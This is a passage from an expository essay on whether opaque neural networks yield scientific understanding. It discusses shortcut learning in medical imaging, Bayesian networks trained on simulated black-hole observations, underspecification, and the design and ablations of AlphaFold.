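The network at the other end guessed from dating-site photographs whether a person was gay or straight. With five photographs of each person, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this to support a theory that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation. They also acknowledged that the network used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. Since all three cases are equally opaque but differ in understanding, Sullivan concludes that opacity can't account for the difference, and she attributes it to the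 strength of the link.

The X-ray studies expose a weakness in the melanoma example. Doctors know at least as much about how pneumonia looks on an X-ray as about how melanoma looks on the skin. That knowledge connects the image with the disease, but it does not show that a particular network relies on the relevant part of the image. A photograph of a mole may also contain a ruler or a pen mark, which the network could use instead. Sullivan partly allows for this, since she wants modellers to use saliency maps to catch problems such as a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But this makes some knowledge of how the network works part of the evidence linking the model to the disease. Her argument still holds for the fine detail of the network, because nobody needs the value of every weight to find out that it relies on a marker.

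### Beisbart's conditions for explaining

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied to Sullivan that she does not consider how-actually explanations, which state why something in fact happened. This objection is overstated, because she discusses such explanations at length. It is stronger against her best example, the melanoma network, which may help a doctor explain why a mole needs a biopsy but does not explain why the mole became cancerous. Räz and Beisbart also distinguish between a tool that helps scientists reach an understanding and one that provides understanding in the way a theory does.

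In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart spelled out what the more demanding kind requires. He combined conditions from different philosophers so that his result would not depend on any one theory. To understand why something is the case, a scientist needs an explanation, an argument that leads to the fact and does more than predict it. It might cite a law, a cause or a mechanism, or fit the fact into a pattern that unifies many others, and it must not contain irrelevant information. The explanation must be correct, at least in its central respects. The scientist must accept it, have good reason to accept it and be able to reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened if the circumstances had been slightly different.

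Beisbart applies these conditions to what he calls the simple setting, in which scientists have trained a network, run it and received a prediction, but know little else. The network's calculation can then be written as an argument with two premises. For Deep Patient, the first would be that the patient's record contains certain entries, and the second that future disease depends on those entries in the way the network's function describes. It follows that the patient will probably develop diabetes. The argument may be sound, but its second premise doesn't include a law, cause or mechanism. One may be hidden in the function, but the scientists cannot tell, so they have no explanation they could accept, justify or use.

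The calculations in a conventional weather simulation are too long for anyone to follow, but meteorologists know that it contains the relevant laws because its programmers built in the equations of fluid motion. Scientists seldom know whether a neural network contains the relevant laws.

Some networks do yield explanations, but they tend to be ones that had explanatory assumptions built into them. One team trained a network on the orbits of the planets and showed that it had recovered Newton's law of gravitation, a case Beisbart sums up as "explanation in, explanation out". Before training, the team had designed the network so that its connections stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and had assumed Newton's second and third laws.

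Beisbart disagrees most sharply with Sullivan about what a strong link would achieve. Suppose a large trial showed that patients whom Deep Patient flags for schizophrenia develop it more often, at every hospital. This would be strong evidence that the model tracks a real correlation, but doctors would know no more about why anyone becomes ill. Sullivan could answer that a correlation is too little, because she asked for a link to causes or dependencies. Beisbart finds her definition unclear on this point. If it does require causes or dependencies, the two are closer than they appear, because establishing the link would include finding out which ones the network has picked up.

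Both accept that networks can contribute to understanding less directly. Beisbart describes a study in which climate researchers ran a machine learning model twice, with and without the human influence on the climate. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included this influence, which supports the claim that humans are a partial cause. But the method works only if changing one input leaves the other causes unchanged. Deep Patient would often violate this condition. It is easy to add three blood tests to a hypothetical record, but in a real one, three extra tests usually mean that a doctor was worried, for reasons the record may not contain.

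### Testing the link from outside

Much of the best evidence about shortcuts came from experiments that did not require interpreting a network's weights. Zech and colleagues changed the training data, DeGrave and colleagues changed the images, and both groups learned something definite about what the networks relied on. Link uncertainty can therefore fall a good deal while the inside of the network remains opaque.

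How much uncertainty researchers can remove depends on the claim. To show that a network detects pneumonia in a particular hospital's patients, they can test it on new patients there. To show that it does so from the state of the lungs, they need more evidence, because they have to rule out other clues one at a time and can test only for clues they have thought of. Sullivan suggests clinical trials and long-term studies to strengthen the link between Deep Patient and the diseases it predicts. Such a trial needs a hypothesis about particular medical factors, which researchers would have to extract from 500 unnamed numbers and the forests of decision trees that use them.

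In particle physics, an outside test has given a positive result. Boge describes how physicists trained a network to recognise collisions that had produced a hypothetical new particle. They gave it basic measurements but not the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from such measurements. They then reweighted the data so that mass no longer distinguished these collisions from others. In the simplest case, the network's performance fell to that of guessing. The network had evidently relied on the information that physicists call mass, and they could show this because they already had the concept and knew how to remove that information from the data.

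Boge thinks that networks often succeed in this way. They develop what he calls functional concept proxies, internal patterns that function as a concept in some tasks but not in others. He doesn't call them concepts because of the mistakes that networks make. In one network that generated pictures of rooms, some units produced recognisable objects and others produced meaningless greyish-violet smudges. In a famous example, a network correctly classified an image of a panda, but classified it as a gibbon after faint noise that people can't see was added. If the network had the concept of a panda, such noise should not matter.

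Engineers call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic with its hoof but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Boge is more worried about the reverse, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans problem. A network might succeed because it has detected a real and general feature of the world for which scientists have no concept. Scientists would then have excellent predictions but no way to develop a matching theory.

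His examples show that this could happen, but not that it has, because all of them are rediscoveries. In one, a network that predicted the motion of a pendulum had three internal units for storing information. One matched the strength of the spring, another matched the damping, and the third was barely active. The researchers recognised these quantities because they knew which ones to compare with the units, which they could not have done for an unknown quantity.

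The X-ray studies suggest that it would be hard to tell whether a medical network had found an unknown sign of disease or learned a shortcut. Networks could identify a hospital from regions of an image in which the researchers saw nothing distinctive, so they clearly can pick up features that people miss, but in that case the feature was useless for diagnosis. Either kind of network would score well on held-out patients, and their saliency maps might mark the same patch of lung. Testing at other hospitals would help to distinguish the two, unless the shortcut worked there too. To settle the question, someone would have to describe the feature well enough for doctors to look for it in patients by other means.

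## Black hole images: networks trained on simulations

Astronomers cannot check a network's estimate of a black hole's spin the way doctors can check a diagnosis against what later happens to the patient, because they do not know any black hole's spin for certain. Zingularity, a set of neural networks for interpreting radio observations of black holes, was therefore trained entirely on simulated observations. Whether its results hold for real black holes depends on how closely the simulations resemble them.

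The real observations came from the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a group of radio telescopes on several continents that observe the same source together. In 2017 it observed two black holes in enough detail to show the glowing gas around them. M87*, at the centre of the galaxy Messier 87, is about 55 million light years away and has the mass of 6.2 billion suns. Sagittarius A*, at the centre of our own galaxy, is about 26,500 light years away and has the mass of 4.1 million suns.

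Each pair of telescopes measures visibilities. A visibility is a complex number, one component of the Fourier transform of the sky's brightness I:

V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy.

Here x and y are directions on the sky, and u and v give the separation of the two telescopes in wavelengths. A complete set of visibilities would determine the picture. The EHT has too few telescopes to sample more than a small part of the set, so many different pictures fit the same data. Astronomers had to add assumptions, such as that the brightness varies smoothly, to produce the well-known images of glowing rings. Zingularity infers physical quantities such as spin directly from the visibilities, without first producing a picture.

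### Making observations of black holes that do not exist

Supervised training needs examples with known answers. A simulation supplies them, because the astronomer chooses the answer first and then calculates what the telescopes would have recorded. *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope I* (Janssen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of 962,000 synthetic observations made this way.

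The first program starts with a ring of weakly magnetised gas around a black hole and simulates how the gas moves by solving the equations for a magnetised fluid in curved spacetime. Small disturbances grow into turbulence, which makes the gas fall inwards and can launch jets. A second program traces rays of light through the gas to calculate how it would look from Earth at a wavelength of 1.3 mm. The standard simulations differ in five quantities.

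| Quantity | Meaning | Values in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Spin | Jc/(GM²) for a black hole of mass M and angular momentum J; the maximum is 1, and negative values mean that the gas circles against the black hole's rotation | −0.94, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.94 |
| Magnetic state | A strong field that can interrupt the inflow (MAD) or a weaker, more turbulent one (SANE) | MAD or SANE |
| R_high | Sets how much hotter the protons in the disc are than the electrons | Up to 160 |
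| Inclination | Angle between the axis of the gas flow and our line of sight | 10° to 170° in steps of 20° |
| Position angle | Direction of that axis on the sky | 0° to 180° in steps of 30° |

The last two rows apply only to Sagittarius A*. M87* has a large jet that shows how the system is oriented, so the team fixed both angles.

The second step was to simulate the measurement. Software modelled how the atmosphere weakens each simulated signal and adds noise and phase errors. It then added thermal noise from the telescopes, errors in each telescope's sensitivity, and leakage between the two polarisations that each telescope records. For Sagittarius A*, it also added the blurring caused by gas between the stars. The team calibrated the synthetic data by the same procedure as the real data, so that any quirks of calibration would occur in both. They varied the errors at random, so the same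 simulated black hole appeared many times with different errors.

M87* changes slowly enough that one simulated image can represent a whole night of observation. The gas around Sagittarius A* changes during an observation, so each synthetic observation of it used a film of 432 images.

*Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope II* (Janssen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the networks, includes an experiment that shows why training data need realistic errors. The team trained a network on 25,000 synthetic observations of Sagittarius A* that contained thermal noise but no other errors. This was only a tenth of the usual training data, but the network's validation errors were much lower than usual because the task was easier. A network trained this way would probably give wrong answers on real observations. A low validation error can therefore be a sign that the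 synthetic data are too simple.

### What a Bayesian network adds

The network receives 43,912 numbers as input for a single observation of M87* and 110,720 for one of Sagittarius A*. Convolutional layers, like those in the X-ray networks, condense these numbers, and fully connected layers turn the result into estimates of the physical quantities.

Each weight in Zingularity's fully connected layers is a normal distribution, rather than the single number used in an ordinary network, and training adjusts the distribution's mean and width. Whenever data pass through the network, the computer draws a new value for each of these weights, so the same input gives a slightly different output each time. For example, if training gives w in the one-parameter model ŷ = wx a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the outputs for the input 10 will have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1.

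The method is called Bayesian because it starts from Bayes' theorem. If H stands for the weights and X for the training data, then

P(H | X) = P(X | H) P(H) / P(X).

The numerator combines how well the weights fit the data with a starting assumption about the weights. The denominator is an integral over all possible weights, which requires too much computation for a large network. Variational inference replaces the exact distribution P(H | X) with a simpler one, q, and adjusts q to make the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two as small as possible. The computer cannot easily calculate D, but it can estimate log P(X) − D without calculating either term separately. Since P(X) does not depend on q, adjusting q to raise this quantity lowers D.

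To analyse a real observation, the team made 1,000 copies of it, each altered by a different plausible set of instrument errors, and passed each copy through the network 1,000 times, producing a million answers. If the answers cluster tightly, the network's estimate is stable. If they spread out or form several clusters, something about the data is hard to interpret. The spread reflects noise in the data and uncertainty about the network's weights, but not mistakes that all the simulations share.

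### Results for the two black holes

*Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope III* (Janssen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports what the networks produced from the 2017 observations.

| | M87* | Sagittarius A* |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 600,000 | 252,000 |
| Free parameters in the network | 1.4 million | 135 million |
| Typical validation error | 0.3% | 10% |
| Spin | −0.5 to −0.94 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
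| Magnetic state | MAD | Undecided |
| R_high | 159.9 | About 14 |
| Inclination | Fixed in advance | 162° or 29° |
| Position angle | Fixed in advance | About 106° or 137° |

The negative spin of M87* means that the gas circles in the opposite direction to the black hole's rotation. USC Viterbi's *Self-learning neural network cracks iconic black holes* (2025) reported the astronomers' suggestion that a merger with another galaxy may have caused this.

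Validation errors were larger for Sagittarius A*, probably because the team had fewer training examples and the source varies during each observation. Both error rates apply only to simulated data. On the real data, the answers spread more widely, which Janssen and colleagues attribute to physics missing from the simulations, gaps between the simulated values, or both.

The R_high estimate for M87* is 159.9, with a spread of about 0.4 either way, and the largest value in the training data was 160. The output layer could produce a higher number, but the network never saw an example of one in training, so the small spread is a poor measure of how precisely the true value is known. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation with a higher R_high might fit better. They also suggest that processes the simulations leave out, such as magnetic reconnection, might give the electrons extra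 energy. The coarse grid of spin values in the training data also affects the spin estimate. The network's answers probably peak at −0.5 and −0.94 because these are neighbouring values on that grid, and the team argues that the true spin most likely lies between them.

For Sagittarius A*, the team found two networks that they considered equally good, which differed only in that one had trained for 60 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the other for 50. One estimated the inclination at 162° and the other at 29°. We see the gas turn clockwise at angles above 90° and anticlockwise at angles below 90°. An inclination of 162° is the same tilt as 18°, seen from the other side, and 18° and 29° differ by less than one step of the training grid. In both estimates, therefore, the axis points roughly towards us, but the gas turns in opposite directions.

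Janssen and colleagues accept that their method cannot determine the direction. They slightly prefer 162° because other instruments have recorded polarised light from Sagittarius A* that loops clockwise. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because the source of the loops moves faster than the gas in standard simulations and may lie outside the main flow. The abstract gives only an inclination of about 20° to 40°, which doesn't show the disagreement between the networks. The Bayesian spreads don't show it either. They are about 2° for the first network and 7° for the second, and each network's answer lies far outside the other's spread.

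News coverage gave the most prominence to the finding that Sagittarius A* spins at almost top speed. Live Science's *Artificial intelligence is not a miracle cure* quoted Reinhard Genzel, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics. He was sympathetic to the project but warned that the relatively low quality of the data could have biased the model in unexpected ways. The networks trained on simulations and output physical quantities, although the article reported that the team had trained the model on discarded telescope data and generated a new image. Genzel's concern still applies to the real observations that the team later fed into the networks. Simulating errors addresses it for the errors astronomers know about, but errors that nobody thought to simulate could still shift the results.

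### Underspecification

Two networks that test equally well but disagree about new data are an example of underspecification. The training data, architecture and loss do not determine which of many functions training will produce, and these functions score about equally well on the usual test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem to wide attention. The 40 researchers, most of them at Google, first illustrated it with a model much simpler than a neural network.

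Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows roughly as e^((β − γ)t), where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and γ is the recovery rate. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference between the two rates. The pairs β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, γ = 0.3 (per day) both give a growth rate of 0.2 and fit the early data equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, about 94 per cent of the population eventually catches the disease with the first pair and 68 per cent with the second.

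D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural network architecture on the same data several times, changing only the random seed. The resulting networks scored almost the same on ordinary held-out data, but their scores varied much more on stress tests, which use data that differ from the training set in some realistic way. For example, the scores of networks that detected eye disease in retinal photographs varied more when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data. The team found similar effects in networks for everyday photographs, text, patient records and genetic data.

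The shortcuts in the X-ray studies arose because the training data favoured a misleading clue, such as the hospital. Underspecification is a different problem, in which several solutions fit the training data equally well and something as arbitrary as the seed can determine which one training reaches. The two problems can occur together.

Zingularity provides newer evidence of the same effect. To choose their networks, Janssen and colleagues tried every combination of three dropout rates, three strengths for each of two penalties on large weights, and five training lengths. They trained each of these 135 combinations three times with different seeds and required the three networks to agree within 10 per cent on every quantity. On simulated validation data, networks with low errors almost always met this requirement. It was harder to meet on the real observations, which in effect served as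 the stress test, because one seed sometimes gave an outlying value for one quantity.

The team rejected combinations that produced such outliers. This removes networks whose answers visibly depend on chance, but the remaining networks can still be wrong. For Sagittarius A*, both training lengths passed the selection but gave opposite directions for the gas. Agreement between seeds therefore does not rule out underspecification.

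The planned number of epochs determines how quickly the learning rate falls. After a short warm-up, the rate at epoch n is the peak rate times (1 + cos(πn/N))/2, where N is the planned number of epochs. At epoch 25, this gives 50 per cent of the peak rate for the shorter run and 63 per cent for the longer one. The two runs therefore took steps of different sizes for most of their training, so the 50-epoch network is not just an earlier version of the 60-epoch one. As with the order of examples in the one-parameter model, we know exactly how the procedures differed but not why this difference led to these answers.

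The results for M87* were less sensitive to such choices. Networks without convolutional layers gave consistent results for the real M87* data, although their validation errors were higher. For Sagittarius A*, the team struggled to find any stable network without convolutional layers.

### Trusting a tool without understanding it

The philosopher Juan Durán argues that scientists can be justified in trusting an opaque program, a view he and Nico Formanek set out in 2018 as computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher may believe a computer's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Evidence of that reliability can include software checks, agreement with measurements or other models, expert judgement and a record of past successes. Scientists trust instruments in much the same way, and many people use a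 microscope successfully without knowing its optics.

Networks have been shown to estimate a black hole's spin successfully only in simulated cases. The most demanding tests in the Zingularity papers used four simulations from a different program than the one that produced the training data.

| Source | True settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M87* | SANE, spin 0, R_high 40 | Close to the true settings |
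| M87* | MAD, spin −0.6, R_high 160 | Several clusters of answers, with the truth among them |
| Sagittarius A* | SANE, spin 0.94, R_high 1, inclination 70° | Close, with small errors in R_high and inclination |
| Sagittarius A* | MAD, spin −0.1, R_high 30, inclination 40° | SANE, spin −0.9, R_high 160, inclination 80° |

The network did well when the true settings were on the training grid and badly when they were not. Janssen and colleagues found that the visibilities in the last test closely resembled those of the wrong simulation. They attribute the failure to the training grid, which is coarse because the simulations take a lot of computing. They suggest that a better trained network would either distinguish the two cases or show more uncertainty. This failure matters for the real result because the spin and R_high estimated for Sagittarius A* also fall between grid values. Four tests,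 one of which the network failed completely, give a reliabilist little evidence for trusting it.

Duede avoids the need for such a record by separating two stages of research. In what philosophers call the context of discovery, scientists look for promising ideas, and in the context of justification they establish whether an idea is true. An opaque network can suggest an idea without weakening the evidence for it, as long as that evidence comes from elsewhere, as it did in the knot example. But Duede thinks opacity does matter if the network's output is itself the finding. High accuracy on held-out data gives some support, but in his view less than most disciplines require. As of 2022, he knew of no established theory that could justify such outputs by reliability alone.

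The Zingularity papers use the network's output as a finding when they report the spin of Sagittarius A*. The team also proposes running new simulations at the estimated values and comparing them in detail with the observations, a use that fits the context of discovery. A good match would support the estimate independently of the network, but not independently of the physics that the new simulations share with the training data.

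### Conditions for using black boxes

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026) hold that opaque methods can support findings if the surrounding research meets certain conditions, a position closer to Durán's than to Duede's. They begin with archived images from the Hubble Space Telescope, in which 11,482 volunteers had found 1,488 asteroid trails. Researchers trained a network on these classifications and used it to find 2,487 more possible trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Experts could check the images themselves, so nobody needed to know how the network recognised a trail.

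Doboszewski and Elder require that the training data for any such method be large and varied enough to include a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and that researchers track the biases their choices introduce. They illustrate the risks with networks that estimated the density of matter in the universe from the properties of a single galaxy, with errors of about 10 per cent. But networks trained on galaxies from one set of cosmological simulations failed on galaxies from another set, and vice versa.

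These two conditions are not sufficient. If scientists have already studied a question by other means, the method must also pass tests against the established results. If the question is new, no such results exist, so the method's results must agree with those of independent methods.

Their paper mentions Zingularity only in a footnote, but the conditions can be applied to it. Zingularity partly meets the condition on variety. The team kept simulations that earlier analyses had disfavoured, so the training data did not simply build in the expected answer. But all the standard simulations share several assumptions, such as pure hydrogen gas and a disc that is not tilted, and the result for M87* suggests that the range of R_high was too narrow.

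Janssen and colleagues tracked many possible biases. For example, plasma between the source and Earth rotates the polarisation of radio waves. When they removed half or all of the average rotation from the data, the results for Sagittarius A* stayed the same, but the results changed when they added a rotation that varied with time. The network evidently relies on how the polarisation varies during the night. This test reduced link uncertainty without anyone interpreting the network's weights.

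Independent agreement is harder to find. An earlier machine learning study also gave M87* a high negative spin and a large R_high, but it used a similar library of simulations, so both could share the same errors. For Sagittarius A*, the EHT collaboration's preferred model of 2024 also has a high spin, 0.94, but its R_high is 160, compared with Zingularity's estimate of about 14. Janssen and colleagues attribute this gap to differences in method. The small tilt of the axis has better support, because flare observations from other instruments also suggest it.

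### When the simulations are opaque

Doboszewski and Elder consider the opacity of the simulations a worse problem than that of the networks. In 2022 the EHT collaboration compared simulations of Sagittarius A* with eleven observational constraints. Five came from the EHT's data on the size and shape of the source, four from other observations, and two from how much the source varies. None of the standard simulations met all eleven. When the two constraints on variability were left out, two simulations met the other nine in every version of the analysis. The collaboration also tried less conventional simulations, for example with tilted discs or gas supplied by the winds of stars. Six of these met all the constraints at first, but each failed at least one when the collaboration ran the simulation for longer.

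According to Doboszewski and Elder, these simulations are opaque because astronomers cannot tell why they fail, not simply because they fail. The simulations may leave out some physics, one of the constraints may be wrong, or numerical errors may distort the predictions. Although the astronomers wrote the equations themselves, they cannot trace the failure to any one assumption. Meteorologists also train networks on data made partly by a physical model, but they are better off because they can check each forecast against the weather.

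A network trained on such simulations inherits their faults, and understanding every weight would not correct those faults. The problem is less serious for M87*, because a clear class of simulations reproduces its main properties. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers have little reason to demand explainable networks if they can establish reliability by other means.

The two networks for Sagittarius A* show a limit to this argument. Both were trained on the same simulations, so faults in the simulations cannot by themselves explain why one network predicts that the gas turns clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and something in their training also contributed. The two sources of opacity probably make each other worse. Underspecified networks tend to make different predictions on data unlike their training data, and the real observations of Sagittarius A* are such data if no simulation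 fully matches it. Better simulations would therefore help with both problems, but they take a lot of computing, and astronomers do not know which assumption to change. Janssen and colleagues plan to develop methods that show which visibilities lead to which predictions. If the two networks use different parts of the data to infer the inclination, astronomers could examine those measurements directly and might learn which prediction to trust.

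## Protein structures: what the architecture of AlphaFold builds in

Biologists can check a predicted protein structure by experiment, which astronomers cannot do with an estimate of a black hole's spin. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The sequence of amino acids is easy to read, but determining the shape takes months to years of laboratory work. By 2021 biologists knew billions of sequences but had determined the structures of only around 100,000 different proteins. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), holds these structures.

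AlphaFold 2, a network built at DeepMind in London, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP14, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had solved but not yet released. Its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe an architecture that draws on much more knowledge of its subject than the networks for X-rays or aftershocks did. This makes AlphaFold 2 a good case for asking how much such knowledge contributes, and how much it helps us understand what the trained network has learned.

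### From a sequence to a structure

First, software searches databases covering more than two billion sequences for relatives of the target protein and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. Each row is a protein and each column is a position in the chain. The alignment contains clues to the protein's shape because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together in evolution. If one of a touching pair has a positive charge and the other a negative charge, a mutation that reverses the first charge may survive only if another mutation reverses the second.

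A simple calculation can detect this. Suppose that in four related proteins the charges at position 12 are +1, −1, +1, −1 and those at position 80 are −1, +1, −1, +1. Multiplying the two charges in each protein and adding the results gives −4. If the charges at position 50 are +1, +1, −1, −1, the same calculation for positions 12 and 50 gives 0. A sum far from zero suggests that two positions depend on each other, possibly because they are close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 performs a similar calculation with learned features in place of charges.

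The results go into the pair representation, a grid with a list of numbers for every pair of positions. For a protein of 300 amino acids, the grid has 90,000 entries. A stack of 48 blocks, which DeepMind named Evoformer, then refines the alignment and the grid together, passing information between them in both directions. The blocks rely on attention, which updates each entry with a weighted mixture of other entries and calculates the weights from the entries themselves.

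The entries in the grid must be consistent to describe a single shape. By the triangle inequality, if amino acids i and k are 5 Å apart and k and j are 4 Å apart, the distance between i and j must be between 1 and 9 Å. Jumper and colleagues therefore designed updates that work on triangles of amino acids. To revise the entry for i and j, the network combines the entry for i and k with the entry for j and k, for every possible k. This design makes the constraint easier to learn but does not enforce it.

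Next, the structure module turns the grid into coordinates. It treats every amino acid as a separate rigid body with its own position and orientation. All the bodies start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them in several rounds. The bodies do not have to stay linked during these rounds, so the chain often breaks. Jumper and colleagues allowed this so that each part could move into place without dragging the rest of the chain.

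The module's attention operation uses squared distances, ‖Tᵢp − Tⱼq‖², between points attached to the amino acids. Here p is a point in amino acid i's own coordinates, q is a point in amino acid j's, and Tᵢ and Tⱼ convert them to shared coordinates. Rotating or shifting the whole protein does not change these distances, so the network does not need to learn from examples that a rotated protein is the same protein.

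The main loss also uses these local coordinates:

loss = average over k and i of min(‖Tₖ⁻¹xᵢ − T*ₖ⁻¹x*ᵢ‖, c).

Here xᵢ is the predicted position of atom i, the stars mark the true structure, and c caps the error. The formula lines up the two structures at one amino acid, measures how far every atom is from its true position, and repeats this for every amino acid. A mirror image of a protein has all the right distances between atoms but a high loss, which is how the network learns to distinguish left-handed from right-handed shapes.

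The computer then feeds the result back in as an extra input and runs the whole network again, for four passes in all. DeepMind calls this recycling.

Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on PDB structures released up to April 2018. They used it to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences without known structures, and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75 per cent of its examples from these predictions and 25 per cent from the PDB, a procedure they call self-distillation. To stop the new network from copying the old one, they gave it smaller alignments and cropped chains.

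| Part of AlphaFold 2 | Knowledge it draws on |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Related proteins have similar shapes, and positions in contact tend to change together |
| Pair representation | A shape depends on relations between pairs of amino acids |
| Triangle updates | Distances among three points must fit together |
| Rigid bodies and their attention operation | The central backbone atoms of an amino acid keep a fixed arrangement, and turning a protein does not change its shape |
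| Penalty for impossible bonds, added late in training | Bond lengths and angles vary little, and atoms cannot overlap |
| Recycling and self-distillation | Nothing specific to proteins |

### Removing parts

To find out which parts mattered, Jumper and colleagues retrained the network with individual parts missing (ablations). They tested each version on the 87 protein domains (compact sections of proteins) of CASP14 and on 2,261 newer chains from the PDB, and compared it with the average result of three complete networks trained with different seeds. Many mechanisms contributed to the accuracy. Recycling helped markedly and self-distillation considerably. The triangle updates use either attention or multiplication. Networks with only one of these forms still produced highly accurate structures, but networks with both did better.

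Two pieces of built-in knowledge mattered less than one might expect. After each prediction, a conventional physics program adjusted the atoms according to the forces between them. This repaired impossible bonds but did not make the overall shape more accurate. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, reported that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module had only a modest effect.

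An ablation measures how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained without a part, and that training can compensate for what is missing. Either form of triangle update can largely replace the other, so neither is indispensable, but the network may still need some way to handle the geometry.

The alignment is harder to replace. Accuracy fell substantially when the alignment held fewer than about 30 sequences and improved little beyond about 100. Jumper and colleagues also ran the finished network on the CASP14 proteins without one or both of two databases of sequences gathered from environmental samples. They scored the predictions on GDT, a measure of structural accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. Leaving out one database lowered the average score by 0.4 or 0.7 points, depending on which was removed. Leaving out both lowered it by 6.1 points, mostly because the scores of a few proteins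 fell by more than 20. The team hypothesizes that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but can then refine that shape without relying much on the alignment.

They also examined the trained network's intermediate states. Keeping its parameters fixed, they trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks to convert that block's output into coordinates. Over four passes, this gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. For a protein named LmrP, the right structure appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the helices and sheets through nearly its full depth. Biologists can thus interpret some of the network's internal states as protein structures, but they still cannot state the rules that lead from one state to the next.

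### Training it again with less data

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's parameters but not its training code. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the training procedure and trained the same architecture from scratch. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the training data, reports that the new network had an average GDT of 73.8 on 90 domains from the next CASP contest, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2.

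Training reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in 3 per cent of the time, so Ahdritz and colleagues could do many short runs on reduced data. Some runs used random samples of protein chains. Others left out whole types of fold, or nearly all examples of either helices (coils) or sheets (strands side by side), the two most common building blocks of proteins. The table gives each run's accuracy on lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 that compares distances between nearby atoms. The fully trained network scores about 0.90.

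| Structures used for training | Chains | lDDT |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | About 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| A tenth of the available fold types | About 6,400 | 0.68 |
| A twentieth of the available fold types | About 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Mainly helices | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Mainly sheets | 21,100 | 0.71 |

Trained on 1,000 chains, the network scored slightly above 0.62, the score the first AlphaFold had reached in 2018 after training on over 100,000 chains. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the new architecture made learning about 100 times more efficient. That factor is rough because the two scores come from different proteins. The number of chains also understates how much information the network received, since every chain still came with its alignment. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2 learns how alignments relate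 to structures, and that biologists had already extracted contacts from alignments without training on any structures.

Training runs that left out some folds suggest that the network learns local patterns more than whole shapes. A network trained mainly on helices placed the strands of a sheet-rich protein in roughly the right region, but not precisely enough to form proper sheets.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tracked the order in which the network learned. Its predictions of short fragments improved first. After 1,000 training steps, fragments of ten amino acids scored above 50 on GDT, while whole proteins scored below 10. By step 3,000, the scores were about 90 and 70, respectively. Helices appeared before sheets, and other elements followed roughly from most to least common. Precise helices and sheets formed only after the overall shape was nearly settled. The review *Deep learning for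 protein structure prediction and design* notes that independent training runs tended to pass through the same stages.

Some runs got stuck, however. Of five runs of the original procedure, two improved quickly, two improved late, and one did not improve in the time available. Stuck runs stayed at an lDDT of 0.30 to 0.35 and, if training continued long enough, suddenly jumped above 0.8. The original procedure applied the cap on the loss to all the examples in most batches, which removed much of the useful signal early on. When Ahdritz and colleagues applied the cap to individual examples instead, all 15 new runs improved quickly. They could not say whether the problem came from their code or from AlphaFold 2's design. This is a clear case of training-opacity, because they could control the behaviour before they could explain it.

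### What AlphaFold 3 left out

AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs. A structure module made for amino acids does not suit this range of chemistry, so Abramson and colleagues removed much of what AlphaFold 2 had built in. They cut the blocks that process the alignment from 48 to four. They also dropped the rigid bodies, the attention operation that ignores rotation, and the penalties for impossible bonds. They kept the pair representation largely unchanged, with 48 blocks to refine it.

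A diffusion module replaced the component that produced coordinates. During training, the computer adds random noise to the true positions of the atoms, and the network learns to predict the positions without the noise. This task depends on fine details such as bond angles when there is little noise, and on the overall shape when there is a lot. To make a prediction, the computer starts from random positions and applies the network repeatedly. Training examples appear in random orientations, so the network has to learn from data to treat all orientations alike, which AlphaFold 2's design guaranteed.

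On 428 structures of proteins with small molecules attached, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule correctly far more often than standard docking programs, even though those programs received the protein's solved structure and AlphaFold 3 did not. It also predicted single proteins more accurately than its predecessor, but it depended on the alignment about as much.

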